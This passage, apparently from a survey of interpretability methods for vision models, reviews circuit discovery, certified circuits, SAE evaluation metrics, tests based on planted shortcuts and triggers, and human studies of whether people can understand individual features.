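### Finding a circuit edge by edge

Reading weights by hand takes too long for a whole network, and it is even harder in a vision transformer, where information also moves between distant patches. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) automate the search for circuits with Vi-CD, a method they adapted from work on language models.

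A transformer carries one vector for each patch through all of its layers. Attention heads add information from other patches, and blocks called MLPs process each patch separately and add their results. The input to any component is therefore a sum of the outputs of earlier ones, and researchers can replace a single term in that sum. Vi-CD works as follows:

1. Represent the network as a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component or to the final scores. The heads in a layer share a single input node, which keeps the number of edges down. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with twelve layers of twelve heads, then has roughly 2,000 edges.
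2. Collect 128 images of one class that the network labels correctly. Pair each with a copy in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background.
3. Run the network on both versions and store every component's output.
4. Take one edge and replace what it carries for the original image with what it carries for the copy. If the score for the class hardly falls, drop the edge and leave the replacement in place. Otherwise keep the edge. Repeat for the next edge.
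5. Run the network with original outputs only on the edges that remain, and measure its accuracy.

In the last step, the input to component $v$ is

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \Big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \Big)$$

where $r_u(x)$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ on the original image, $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is its output on the copy, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The circuit is faithful if its accuracy is within a chosen margin of the full network's. Żukowska and colleagues select edges by their effect on the score and check faithfulness by accuracy, so that they don't judge a circuit on the same quantity they used to build it.

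In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, circuits with under 10% of the edges (fewer than about 200) classified images of their class almost perfectly. The best competing method, EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges to do equally well.

This test uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that favoured "husky" for any input would also pass. A harder test combines the circuits for two classes and runs the combined circuit on images of both. Żukowska and colleagues report that such circuits can distinguish the two classes without further training.

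### What a foreground circuit leaves out

Vi-CD can detect only what differs between an image and its copy. Suppose three edges contribute to the "husky" score for a dog in the snow, and the method drops any edge whose replacement lowers the score by less than 0.2:

| What the edge carries | Original image | Dog painted out | Fall in score | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| face | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | yes |
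| fur | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | no |
| snow | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | no |

The full network's score is 4.8. The circuit contains only the edge for the face, yet its score is 3.0 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 4.7, because the copy still has snow in it. The circuit would pass the faithfulness test even though nearly a third of the score comes from a feature it omits.

Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it keeps circuits focused on the object. That suits a study of how a network recognises a husky's face. But someone who suspects that the classifier relies on snow could inspect the circuit, find nothing about snow and wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it. A better pairing for this purpose would keep the dog and replace the background, so that the edges carrying information about snow would differ between the two versions.

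### Steering CLIP away from written words

Żukowska and colleagues chose a different pairing to study typographic attacks, in which text added to a picture misleads the model. For example, CLIP may label a photograph of a dog "orange" if that word is written across it. They used pictures with text as the originals and the same pictures without text as the copies, so the resulting circuits reflect the text's influence.

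For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its outputs with and without text to get a direction $v$. They then steered the component's output $h$ at each patch away from it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0,c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the whole part of the output that points along $v$. Outputs that point the other way do not change.

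For large text, steering reduced the share of images that CLIP labelled with the written word from 39.1% to 2.8%. Żukowska and colleagues report results at a steering strength chosen to cut misreadings by about 90%, so the change in accuracy is more informative than the size of this fall. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. On images with text it rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, so CLIP recovered most but not all of its accuracy. For text placed around the border, accuracy on ordinary images fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

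Steering the same number of random edges reduced misreadings much less, and steering only edges outside the circuit sometimes increased them. These results are good evidence that the circuit carries the influence of text. The team also used RoCOCO, a benchmark in which some captions contain inserted words for dangerous things such as weapons, to measure how often harmless pictures retrieved the altered captions. Steering along the circuit for assault rifles lowered this rate from 11.7% to 5.2%, but steering along random edges lowered it to 9.1%, so about two-fifths of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

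### Circuits made of readable parts

A Vi-CD edge shows that information passes from one head to a later component, but not what the information is. Circuits made of units or latents are easier to read because researchers can look at the images that activate each node. But Żukowska and colleagues point out that removing a polysemantic unit interferes with everything it does, whereas patching an edge affects only one route.

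Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build several small circuits for one image. They start from units whose activation on the image is in the top 1% compared with other images. They set each of these units to zero and record which units in the next layer lose the most activation. They keep a connection only if the images that most strongly activate the two units also overlap more than average, which is meant to exclude links between unrelated features. They then repeat the process from the newly added units. For a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

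To check that these circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues removed all the circuits' units from ResNet-50. The average score fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing equally many units outside the circuits left it at 16.1, and removing random units left it at 15.7. They also used the method to examine why ResNet-50 labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, "soccer ball". Switching off a circuit that responded to images typical of soccer balls raised the "schipperke" score, as did doubling the activations in a circuit for features of the breed. Such evidence would help someone dispute a label, because it identifies what misled the classifier and what it underweighted.

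The method zeroes one unit at a time, so it can miss a feature that another unit also provides. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several circuits, and that some strong connections remain hard to interpret.

Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use SAE latents as nodes instead of units. They train an SAE at every layer and estimate the importance of the link from latent $u$ to a later latent $d$ as

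$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the score for the label relative to the average score, and $u'$ is the latent's median strength over the dataset. The product estimates how much the score would change through $d$ if $u$ moved to its median value. It takes a few seconds per image, but it is accurate only if the network behaves almost linearly over that range.

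In a circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the early layers had latents for the colour green. A latent for round shapes appeared by layer 6, one for round fruit by layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Another circuit built a curve detector from line detectors, much as InceptionV1 does, although the two architectures are very different.

In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, these latents preserved 94% of the score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 61% for circuits of single units and 30% for random latents. The evidence for the links between latents is weaker. Removing a circuit's earlier latents reduced its later ones by 55% on average, compared with 36% in random circuits.

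Kim and colleagues also tested whether such circuits help to correct known shortcuts. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one photograph of a freight car included latents for graffiti, containers and wheels. For each of seven classes, the researchers used a single image to find a shortcut latent, then ablated it. Pictures of the real object outscored pictures containing only the shortcut 85% of the time before ablation and 90% afterwards, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. A method that analysed the whole training set for each class reached 92%. This is stronger evidence than the blue jay example, because the shortcuts were already known and the researchers measured the effect over many pictures.

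These circuits average over all the patches in an image, so they don't record where a feature appears. They also leave out the attention heads and MLP blocks, so they show which latents influence one another but not how. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* keeps the location by tying each concept vector to the pixels that produced it. Its graph also uses gradients to link concepts across layers, but averages them along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. Kim, Han and Kwak chose this version by adding or deleting the most important concepts in earlier layers and checking how well the later ones responded as predicted.

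### Shared circuits as evidence of shared categories

Circuits can also suggest which classes a network groups together. Żukowska and colleagues measure the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. In CLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit overlapped most with the circuits for rifles and assault rifles. The pattern held among edges that appeared in every repeat of the search, so chance differences between runs don't explain it.

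This is evidence that related classes share processing, but not necessarily that they share features. Each edge carries a vector of hundreds of numbers, so it could carry ear shape for one class and something unrelated for another, just as cars and dogs share units in InceptionV1. Very high overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that the network treats two classes as one. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports overlaps between category circuits ranging from under 1% to over 99%. If a network can distinguish two categories that share 99% of their circuits, it must use the remaining 1% or differences in what the shared parts carry.

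Shared features are more direct evidence. Kwon and colleagues found a wheel circuit shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans, and a radiating-pattern circuit shared by daisies and peacocks. No ImageNet label groups daisies with peacocks, and few people would. Kim and colleagues compared circuits for pairs of images and found that two images of the same class used increasingly similar latents in later layers, while images of different classes still had little in common. Comparing husky circuits with malamute and flute circuits in this way would better test whether the network groups the two breeds.

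### Why repeated searches disagree

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times for each class, using a different sample of 128 images each time. The overlap between circuits for the same class was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. At that level, two circuits of 200 edges each would share between 150 and 178 edges. About a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of runs, and edges leading out of attention heads were the least reliable.

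They attribute the differences mainly to redundancy in the network. If two edges can replace each other, Vi-CD drops whichever it tests first and then keeps the other. Small differences between samples can also determine which edge Vi-CD keeps, which affects its later choices. On this view, each circuit is one of several correct answers, and researchers should report a distribution of circuits instead of a single one.

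In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) suspect the methods instead. They argue that a search for circuits can fit the particular images it uses, including irrelevant details in them. They cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that circuits in a language model changed markedly when researchers only paraphrased the prompts.

Their remedy is to repeat a search 1,000 times, each time deleting each image with a probability of 60%. Components that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits go into the certified circuit. The method certifies components that appear in under 5% as excluded and leaves the rest undecided, though these also stay out of the circuit. It works with units or edges and with many existing search methods.

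The guarantee rests on a short calculation. If one image changes, the 60% of samples that omit it are unaffected, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most 40 percentage points. A share of 95% would still be at least 55%, which is a majority. For $r$ changed images, a deletion probability of $p$ and a voting threshold of $\tau$, the condition is

$$p^{\,r} \;\ge\; 1.5 - \tau$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this holds for one image ($0.6 \ge 0.55$) but not for two ($0.36 < 0.55$). The usual settings for image classifiers therefore guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or swapping any one image will not reverse a certified decision. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes with larger datasets, but by this formula each search must then delete about 99% of the examples.

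The guarantee covers stability but not correctness. If every photograph of a husky contains snow, the components for snow will receive nearly every vote. The method is better at removing components for things that appear in only some of the images. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, most of the undecided units responded to hands and wrists or to patterns unrelated to watches. Anani and colleagues count their removal as an improvement because hands are not part of the concept of a watch. But if the network uses hands to recognise watches, the smaller circuit is a less accurate description of the classifier, even though it matches the concept better. The undecided units are therefore a good place to start looking for shortcuts.

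On ImageNet, certified circuits in ResNet-101 labelled 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find unusually difficult, the figures were 94%, 60% and 7%. Anani and colleagues conclude that certified circuits capture the concept better. However, each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a bias towards that label would also raise its score. A circuit that labels 94% of images correctly when the full network manages only 7% also can't be a faithful account of what the network does with those images. Kim and colleagues cap their faithfulness score at 100% for this reason.

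Both explanations probably account for part of the disagreement between runs. Vi-CD's circuits became steadily more alike as the sample grew from 8 images to 128, so part of the disagreement comes from using too few images. Redundancy could still contribute, since which of two almost interchangeable edges is kept could depend on the images in a small sample. Certified circuits usually stayed accurate after losing their unstable parts, which suggests that many of those parts were unnecessary. But this result may not apply to Vi-CD, because the searches used in that work score each component separately and would tend to keep both of two interchangeable components, whereas Vi-CD would keep one.

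A direct test would compare two circuits for the same class, identify the edges unique to each, and patch those two sets in the full network, first separately and then together. If the sets are redundant, patching both should do much more harm than patching either alone. If the extra edges are accidents of the sample, patching both should do little harm. Redundancy also matters for corrections, because a developer who removes one route by which snow influences the "husky" score would still need to check on new images that the network has no other such route.

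Running such tests on many classes would take a lot of compute. Vi-CD has to patch each edge at least once, so 2,000 edges and 128 images require about 256,000 evaluations per circuit, or five million for 20 repeats. Doubling both the layers and the heads per layer would multiply the number of edges by about eight. Gradient-based estimates take much less compute but can be poor. On ViT-B, the simplest of them, EAP, did little better than choosing edges at random. Certification takes only about 2.4 times as much compute as a single search, because it can store the results for each image and reuse them across the 1,000 samples. Reusing results would be harder with Vi-CD, where each decision depends on the edges already removed.

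## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

When two searches return different circuits for "husky", nobody can look up which one is right. Researchers can instead test methods on cases where they know the answer. They can plant a shortcut, for example by pasting a tag onto every training image of one class, and confirm that the classifier relies on it. They can also use images in which people have already marked the concepts. They then hide the answer from the method, or from the person using it, and check whether the method reveals it.

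### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class only. To test whether a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched. If more than 85% switched, they classed the classifier as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class, they classed it as normal.

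When the tag was in the image, the heatmaps of classifiers that used the tag highlighted it. On the bone-age task, these heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that was bright only on the tag, where 1 means identical. The normal classifiers ignored the tag, but their heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses it.

A user who doesn't suspect a shortcut may look only at images without the tag. On these images, three of the four heatmap methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between the two kinds of classifier (0.35 to 0.39), so the shortcut did affect the heatmaps. But an auditor usually has only one classifier, with no second one to compare it to, and couldn't infer the tag from a slightly unusual heatmap of an untagged hand.

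Concept vectors did better, but only for users who knew which shortcut to look for. When the researchers supplied examples of the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both, and it raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. It missed the blur even with examples. When the researchers tested only ordinary clinical concepts, its scores did not differ significantly between classifiers with and without the shortcut. Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction had a similar weakness, because someone first had to choose a test image that contained the shortcut.

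The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who had no warning about shortcuts, the median rating was 4 for those who saw only the faulty classifier's predictions and 3 for those who also saw explanations. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

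*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some of them may be effective. Both papers treat the case where the user has no particular shortcut in mind as the one that matters.

### Triggers that no available image contains

A dataset may also contain no example of the feature that causes a mistake. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, studied this case by planting twelve triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They altered a small share of the training images or their labels so that a particular feature would produce a particular wrong label. Four triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the look of jellybeans. The other four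 were ordinary objects, so a photograph containing a fork might be labelled "cicada". The patches and styles caused the intended mistake on 82% to 100% of new images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues first made the task as easy as possible by giving 16 heatmap methods images that contained the patches. Most still struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did. They then tested nine methods that don't need such images because they construct inputs that push the network towards a chosen label. A thousand people used the results to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people pick correctly more than 50% of the time, and none worked in general for style triggers.

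In the same experiment, pictures that strongly activated single units just below the scores helped people less than pictures that strongly activated the label's own output. Casper and colleagues think this is most likely because recognising a trigger depends on several units, and because many of the pictures show features unrelated to the trigger.

In a follow-up contest, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a modified version of one of these methods beat the earlier best result of 49%. The organisers describe such tests as a basic sanity check. Casper and colleagues had warned that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. Multiple choice makes the task easier still, because a vague picture with prongs may be enough for someone to pick "fork" from a list. The contest therefore also included four secret triggers, among them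 a spoon and a potted plant, that entrants had to identify by any method.

### Measuring how much a classifier relies on a shortcut

Later tests vary the strength of the shortcut and check whether a method's output changes with it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tested ICON, a method for auditing many concepts at once, on ten skin-cancer classifiers that relied to different degrees on signs of a microscope in the image. As reliance grew, the share of importance that ICON gave to "microscope", out of 18 concepts, rose from about 0% to 43%, while a simpler linear probe reached only 12%. Scores from two kinds of concept vector fluctuated but stayed high throughout, so they would have wrongly flagged classifiers that did not use the shortcut.

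*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test in which a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, was added to between none and all of the training images. The more a classifier relies on the block, the less important the real concepts in the picture should be. But on a dataset of faces, the average importance that one version of PCBM, a method that approximates an existing classifier with named concepts, gave to the real concepts rose sharply when every training image had a block. This happened because the classifier no longer worked on images without a block and the approximation produced arbitrarily large weights.

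*DDxBasis* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, using a method that splits a medical classifier's scores exactly into contributions from separate axes. The researchers planted a green dot in skin images. Most of the dot's effect fell on one axis, and removing that axis removed the effect. An image-and-text model, asked to name the axis from a list of clinical terms, common artefacts and dots in six colours, ranked "a green dot" first in all three repeats. But the researchers had located the axis by comparing images with and without the dot, and had put the right name on the list. The test therefore shows that the method can isolate and remove a shortcut, but not that an auditor who had never heard of the dot would have picked out that axis.

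### Scores that miss wrong labels

The same approach can test the scores used to judge descriptions of units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* expresses 19 earlier evaluation methods in one framework, NeuronEval. Each method starts with one list of how active the unit is on each input and another of whether the described concept is present in that input. The methods differ in where the concept labels come from, which inputs they use, whether they use whole images or parts of them, and how they turn the two lists into a score.

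If a description is right, corrupting its labels should lower its score. The missing-labels test deletes about half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and those are exactly the images that show a dog:

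| Labels for "dog" | Images labelled | Labelled and active | Share of active images that have the label | Share of labelled images that activate the unit | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| half missing | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 100 wrong ones added | 200 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Recall, which in NeuronEval's terms is the share of active images that have the label, stays perfect when half the labels are wrong. Precision, the share of labelled images that activate the unit, stays perfect when half the labels are missing. Accuracy barely changes in either case, because most images neither show a dog nor activate the unit. For a unit active on only 10 of the 10,000 images, losing half the labels would lower accuracy by 0.0005, less than the 0.001 drop that the tests require. This matters for SAE latents, many of which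 are active very rarely. Intersection over union, the score used in Network Dissection, falls by half in both tests.

The researchers ran the tests on real units from image and language models and on idealised units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in every version. Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when half of the sample came from the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, a common way to reduce labelling.

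These results weaken some of the evidence for automatic names. When raters judge whether a name fits a unit's strongest images, as they did for Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, they measure something close to recall, so "animal" would do as well as "dog" for a unit that responds only to dogs. Scores based on newly generated images, such as one used to evaluate MAIA, tend to favor names that are too narrow, and "poodle" could pass for a unit that responds to every dog. The paper suggests using raters to measure recall and generated images to measure precision, then calculating F1 from both.

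A second comparison used units whose meaning the researchers already knew. Most were last-layer units, each of which should match its own label. The researchers checked how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 and recall 0.67. Units in earlier layers may behave differently, and the researchers stress that a score can pass their tests and still not be a good one, though a good score must pass them. The framework also covers only what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the label.

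### Matching latents to annotated concepts

An SAE may divide one human concept among several latents, so matching each concept to only one latent can underrate a good dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match each concept to a small group of latents instead. Their method picks the latent that best fits the concept's labelled images, sets aside the images that latent covers, and looks for another latent that fits the rest. It stops after three latents, or sooner if adding another does not improve the group's F1 score.

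Suppose 100 photographs show a dog. One latent is active on 60 of them and on nothing else, perhaps because it responds to heads facing left. Another is active on the remaining 40 and on 10 photographs without dogs. Their individual F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.53. If a photograph counts as "dog" whenever either latent is active, the score is 0.95. Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain good matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

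A latent can match "dog" and still respond to something that usually accompanies dogs. To test for this, the team used an image-editing model to change one thing at a time. In photographs of birds, it changed a single attribute, such as a breast from plain to spotted. In everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object. After checking, 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. The resulting measure, TAPAScore, is

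$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the latents for the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute. Suppose that the "spotted" latents switch on in 50 of 100 pairs and off in 5, while the "plain" latents switch off in 40 and on in 10. The score is then 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where nothing is added.

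Both the matching score and TAPAScore were clearly lower for an untrained SAE than for trained ones, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Some established measures did not pass this check. A monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, hardly changed. A measure of how well the SAE preserves which images are near one another was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

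The team then varied the dictionary size from 128 to 4,096 entries. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 entries, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had latents that matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. On everyday scenes, TAPAScore also fell at the largest sizes for three of the four types of SAE.

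This pattern did not always hold. The fourth type of SAE, Matryoshka, which learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, was still improving on scenes at 2,048 entries. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the declines were mostly milder, and on birds the Matryoshka SAE did best at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, which seems a sensible starting point, but the best size depends on the SAE, the network and the images.

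The edits are also imperfect. In a blind recheck of bird pairs that the automatic filter had not flagged, reviewers rejected about 11%. Latents matched to attributes that the edit should not have affected still changed in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but the rate for birds is about one in five. Some of the changes may come from faulty edits and others from latents that respond to more than their label. One latent matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis pictures, including one with no ball.

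### Metrics that disagree

Researchers often have no annotations, so they judge an SAE by measures that don't need them. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared six such measures with an automatic score meant to reflect human judgement. To compute the score, they cut each image into 16 squares and had a model caption each square. They then gave a language model the captions for five images that strongly activated a latent, along with the latent's activation in each square, and had it write an explanation of the latent. The language model used this explanation to predict the latent's activations on ten other images. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

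Across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset, only three of the 21 possible pairs among the seven measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction. Two of these correlations went against the theory behind SAEs. For example, SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have more near-duplicate dictionary entries, although the theory calls for both sparse codes and distinct entries. The automatic score did not correlate strongly with any other measure. The combination with the highest automatic score, 0.43, had one of the lowest monosemanticity scores, and the combination with the highest monosemanticity score had an automatic score of only 0.16.

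Part of this disagreement probably comes from the set-up. The monosemanticity formula used here averages over all pairs of images, including images on which the latent is inactive. A latent fully active on ten identical images out of 1,000 would therefore score about 0.0001, despite its consistency. The SAEs were also unusual in how many latents were active. In the standard type, about half of the 12,288 latents were active on a typical patch, whereas Klotz and colleagues mostly allowed 32 active latents per image. Because there were only three types of SAE, each with a nearly constant share of active latents, any correlation with sparsity mostly reflects differences between the types.

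Chiaburu and colleagues checked the automatic score against answers from only 16 participants about two latents, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the automatic and participant scores had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The procedure also takes half of its test images from those that activate the latent most, the kind of sampling that made correlation fail NeuronEval's extra-labels test. It may therefore give high scores to descriptions that are too broad, and the researchers report that the explanations mostly used rather generic words. A low score is also ambiguous, because the captions may have left out whatever the latent responds to.

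The study is therefore stronger evidence against trusting any single measure than it is for trusting its own measure. A developer who reports only that an SAE reconstructs activations well, or that its latents are monosemantic, has not shown that people could understand or check its categories.

### Categories without a name

In nearly all of these tests, people specified the right answer in advance, so it had to be something people can recognise and describe. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that a concept missing from the annotations cannot be matched to any latent. A latent that captures a real but unannotated category therefore gets no credit in their score, just like one that captures nothing. They suspect that some unmatched latents carry background or low-level information that is important to the network.

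The results also give reason to doubt that the methods would work on unnamed categories. Methods that found a hospital tag failed on a blurred background, which is easy to overlook. People identified some patches but hardly any styles. The SAE latents matched to "purple underparts", a rare attribute in the bird photographs, had no purple birds among the four images that activated them most strongly. Performance fell as the planted or annotated feature became harder to see, harder to describe or less common, and an unnamed category could well be all three.

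Some tests, such as the one Korznikov and colleagues ran on artificial activations, do not need concepts that have names. But their test used a single direction for each feature, so it could not show how a method handles a category that forms a loop or a curve. In a more demanding test, researchers would train a classifier on classes that differ by a rule with no everyday name, such as a subtle statistical property of a texture, and hide the rule from the people using the method. Those people would pass if they could sort new images as the classifier does, even if they could not put the rule into words.

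## Experiments on whether people can tell what a feature stands for

People can show that they understand a feature, without naming it, by predicting which new images will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a simple task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and most later experiments build on or challenge it.

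### Choosing between two images

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared between the sets, and the participant had to pick the one that also activated the unit strongly. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

People chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were artificial images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. With ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, people chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. This result was awkward for research on InceptionV1, much of which relied on artificial images. People who had worked with such networks did no better than people who had not.

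Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict which of two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, would activate a unit more. Participants were right 66% to 68% of the time with examples to guide them, and 60% of the time without. The examples therefore added at most 8 of the 18 percentage points by which the best result exceeded chance.

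Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task on 767 units in nine models. They thought that larger models might have clearer units, because a model with more units has less need for superposition. People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for every model, and no newer model did better than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of activation.

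### Right answers by elimination

Borowski and colleagues said they were "often surprised" when participants found the correct image, and could not explain how participants had done it. Three participants mentioned that the images that activated the unit least had been important to their decisions, which may be part of the explanation. If those images show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

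Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, identified what they call a semantic confound in the task and added a control for it. Their 481 participants found directions from a learned dictionary easier to recognise than single units, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 appeared more readable than VGG16 only when people judged dictionary directions. The lack of differences among the nine models may therefore partly reflect the use of single units.

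Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people could do the task with almost no information about the unit. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the rest of the task the same. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

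The published scores for these models were 83% and 80%, which put ResNet-50 ahead. Measured from their own baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points up and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the ranking reverses. However, subtraction is not the only way to correct for guessing. Suppose people understand the unit in a share $k$ of trials and always answer those correctly, and otherwise do only as well as the baseline $b$. Their accuracy $a$ is then $k + (1-k)b$, which gives

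$$k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

For ResNet-50 this is 0.23/0.40, or 57.5%, and for ViT-B/32 it is 0.264/0.464, or 56.9%, so the two models are nearly equal after the correction. The control experiment is good evidence that raw scores from the old task are not comparable between models, but it doesn't settle which of these two is easier to interpret. It also casts doubt on automatic versions of the task, such as the one in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), to the extent that they reproduce the same scores.

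### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They compared six vision transformers. Two, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, meaning they learned to predict labels. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for reuse in many tasks. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

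The features were SAE latents from each model's last representation. To make sure they mattered for classification, the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each model and took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. After excluding latents that were active on more than a tenth of all patches, they kept the three that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different latents.

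For each latent, participants saw an artificial image that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the latent and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 participants who passed attention and comprehension checks, 228 of whom did the pointing task.

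The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score, which they call localizability, is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

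If 80% of a heatmap's pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one higher than 40% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But someone clicking at random on this heatmap would average only 0.35, because most of its pixels are below average. Random clicks score lower when a few bright pixels pull the average up, so the scoring gives no advantage to models whose features occupy small areas.

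CLIP scored the plausibility of descriptions by measuring how well the text matched small crops around the brightest point of each of the nine heatmaps. A language model scored agreement by measuring how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent were.

### Supervised models ahead of foundation models

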